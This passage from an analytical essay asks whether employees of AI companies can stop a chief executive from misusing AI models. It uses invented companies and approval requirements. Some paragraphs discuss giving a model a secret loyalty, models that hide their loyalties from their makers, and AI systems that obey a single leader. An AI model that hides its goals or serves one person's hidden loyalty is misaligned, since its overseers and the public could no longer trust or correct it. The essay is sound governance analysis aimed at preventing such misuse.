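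If the controls do work, they restrain the leader, rather than the company's dependence on its staff. Independent reviewers could restrain the leader in the same way at a company of 40 people. The staff-leverage argument would then reach the correct conclusion for the wrong reason.

### What automation does to each requirement

As AI systems take over more of the work, the number of people needed to run the company will probably fall gradually. Suppose the invented company keeps all 1,000 employees but can soon manage with any 400 of them, and later with any 200. Stopping it would take 601 refusals, and later 801, up from 401.

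If the company also dismissed people it no longer needed, those who stayed could become harder to replace. If 250 employees remained and the company needed any 200 of them, 51 refusals would leave it with too few. But the leader would have chosen which 250 stayed.

The operating requirement may not reach zero for a long time. *Machine organizations*, a forum essay about companies run by AI, describes a hypothetical version of OpenAI in which machines have replaced the chief executive, researchers and sales staff, but people still work as data-centre technicians. The technicians could switch the company off, but they would have little idea what its models were doing.

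The number of people needed for a misuse could fall much more suddenly. Suppose that AI systems take over the jobs of the 20 administrators and nobody else's. The company now needs 580 of its remaining 980 employees to run, so it would still take 401 refusals to shut it down. But if the new systems have the administrators' permissions and obey the leader, the number of people the leader needs for the misuse falls from two to zero.

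Automating research needn't reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to misuse the company's AI. If two people have to approve every change to the weights, the leader still needs both of them, however much of the research AI systems do. Davidson said on 80,000 Hours that the worst arrangement would be for all the AI systems to report to one person. A company could instead automate each team's work separately and keep people in charge of each team, with enough separation to stop anyone from interfering with the whole system. The leader would then still need several people's cooperation.

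Automation could even make misuse harder. Davidson suggested that if every capable AI system refused to help create an obedient one, an obedient system would be very hard to get. This arrangement would tend to maintain itself, because each generation of AI would help protect the next. But it would have to be in place before anyone built an obedient system powerful enough to get around it.

Announcements about automated research reveal little about any of this. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had created an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps to build more powerful successors. The claim is about operating work, in this case the research that an AI system can do. Outsiders can't learn from it whose orders the system follows, who can change the company's models, or how many people have to approve a change.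 A company could give its chief executive unmonitored access to everything without automating any research, or automate 90% of its research and still require two approvals for changes to its models.

The same gap affects predictions about when staff will lose their power. Lovely expects AI researchers' leverage to disappear once AI systems can do all AI research and development. That is a reasonable estimate of when researchers could no longer stop the company by leaving. But they could lose their power to prevent a misuse years earlier if somebody changes a few permissions, or keep it after their research jobs end if the company retains them as approvers.

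A leader who needs no human helpers also has to trust the AI completely. Filan argued on AXRP that anyone who gave a model a secret loyalty would have learned that models can hide their loyalties, and should worry that the model was hiding another one from them. He thought the head of an AI company, who presumably has a comfortable life already, might not want to take a one in 20 chance of that. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that releases a model widely may already have accepted a similar risk. He conceded that a plotter would probably want to spread the model faster than other companies spread theirs, so someone worried about its real goals might hesitate. This fear could restrain some leaders, but it doesn't depend on their staff.

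### Four imagined companies

Four invented companies show when the staff-leverage argument works. Alder and Birch each have 1,000 employees and need 600 of them to operate. Cedar and Elm have automated most of their work, and each needs 30 of its 40 employees. A leader who wanted to misuse a model would need eight other people at Alder or Cedar, but could do it alone at Birch or Elm.

| Company | Needed to operate | Others needed for the misuse | Does the argument hold? |
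|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 600 of 1,000 | 8, one from each of eight teams | Yes, if those people would know what they were helping with |
| Birch | 600 of 1,000 | None | Only against slow or open attempts |
| Cedar | 30 of 40 | 8, each with a veto | No, but the eight may still restrain the leader |
| Elm | 30 of 40 | None | No, unless the technicians find out in time |

At Alder, the leader needs the staff both to run the company and to misuse it. The misuse depends on the work of all eight teams, so any one of them can stop it by refusing. A walkout by most of the company would probably include at least one entire team. All three premises could therefore be true. However, a leader who gave each team a plausible false reason for its work might get their help without any of them realising there was something to refuse.

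The confusion could do the most harm at Birch. Its employees could ruin the company by leaving, and might well win a dispute over a contract. They could easily conclude that they can also stop their chief executive from misusing a model, although the chief executive can do that without asking any of them. If they believe they already have this power, they have less reason to demand the access rules that would give it to them.

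Yet they are in a good position to get those rules, because the company can't train its next model without them. They could refuse to work on it until the company required the chief executive to get other people's approval before using or changing the models, which would make Birch more like Alder. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that companies put internal controls in place while they still have thousands of researchers, before perhaps five people are left and AI does nearly all the work.

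The argument's first premise is false for Cedar, because its leader hardly needs any staff. The leader may still be unable to misuse the models, because any of the eight approvers can say no. How much protection this gives depends on who appoints the approvers. If they owe their jobs to the leader, few other people in a company of 40 might object when one of them is replaced. If several of them answer to a regulator or an independent board, Cedar could be safer than Birch even though it has a twenty-fifth of the staff.

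Elm resembles one of Forethought's scenarios, in which the head of a national AI project replaces dozens of human teams with AI systems that answer only to him. Eleven of Elm's 40 employees could still stop its computers by refusing to work, far fewer than the 401 needed at Birch. But they would have to discover the misuse first, and the leader could have chosen technicians who didn't ask questions.

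No leading AI company runs on 40 people, so real companies currently have more in common with Alder and Birch. A company can resemble either one, depending on what its leader wants to do. If its chief executive would need several teams' help to give a model a secret loyalty, but has an unmonitored account on its strongest model, the company is like Alder for creating the secret loyalty and like Birch for getting private advice.
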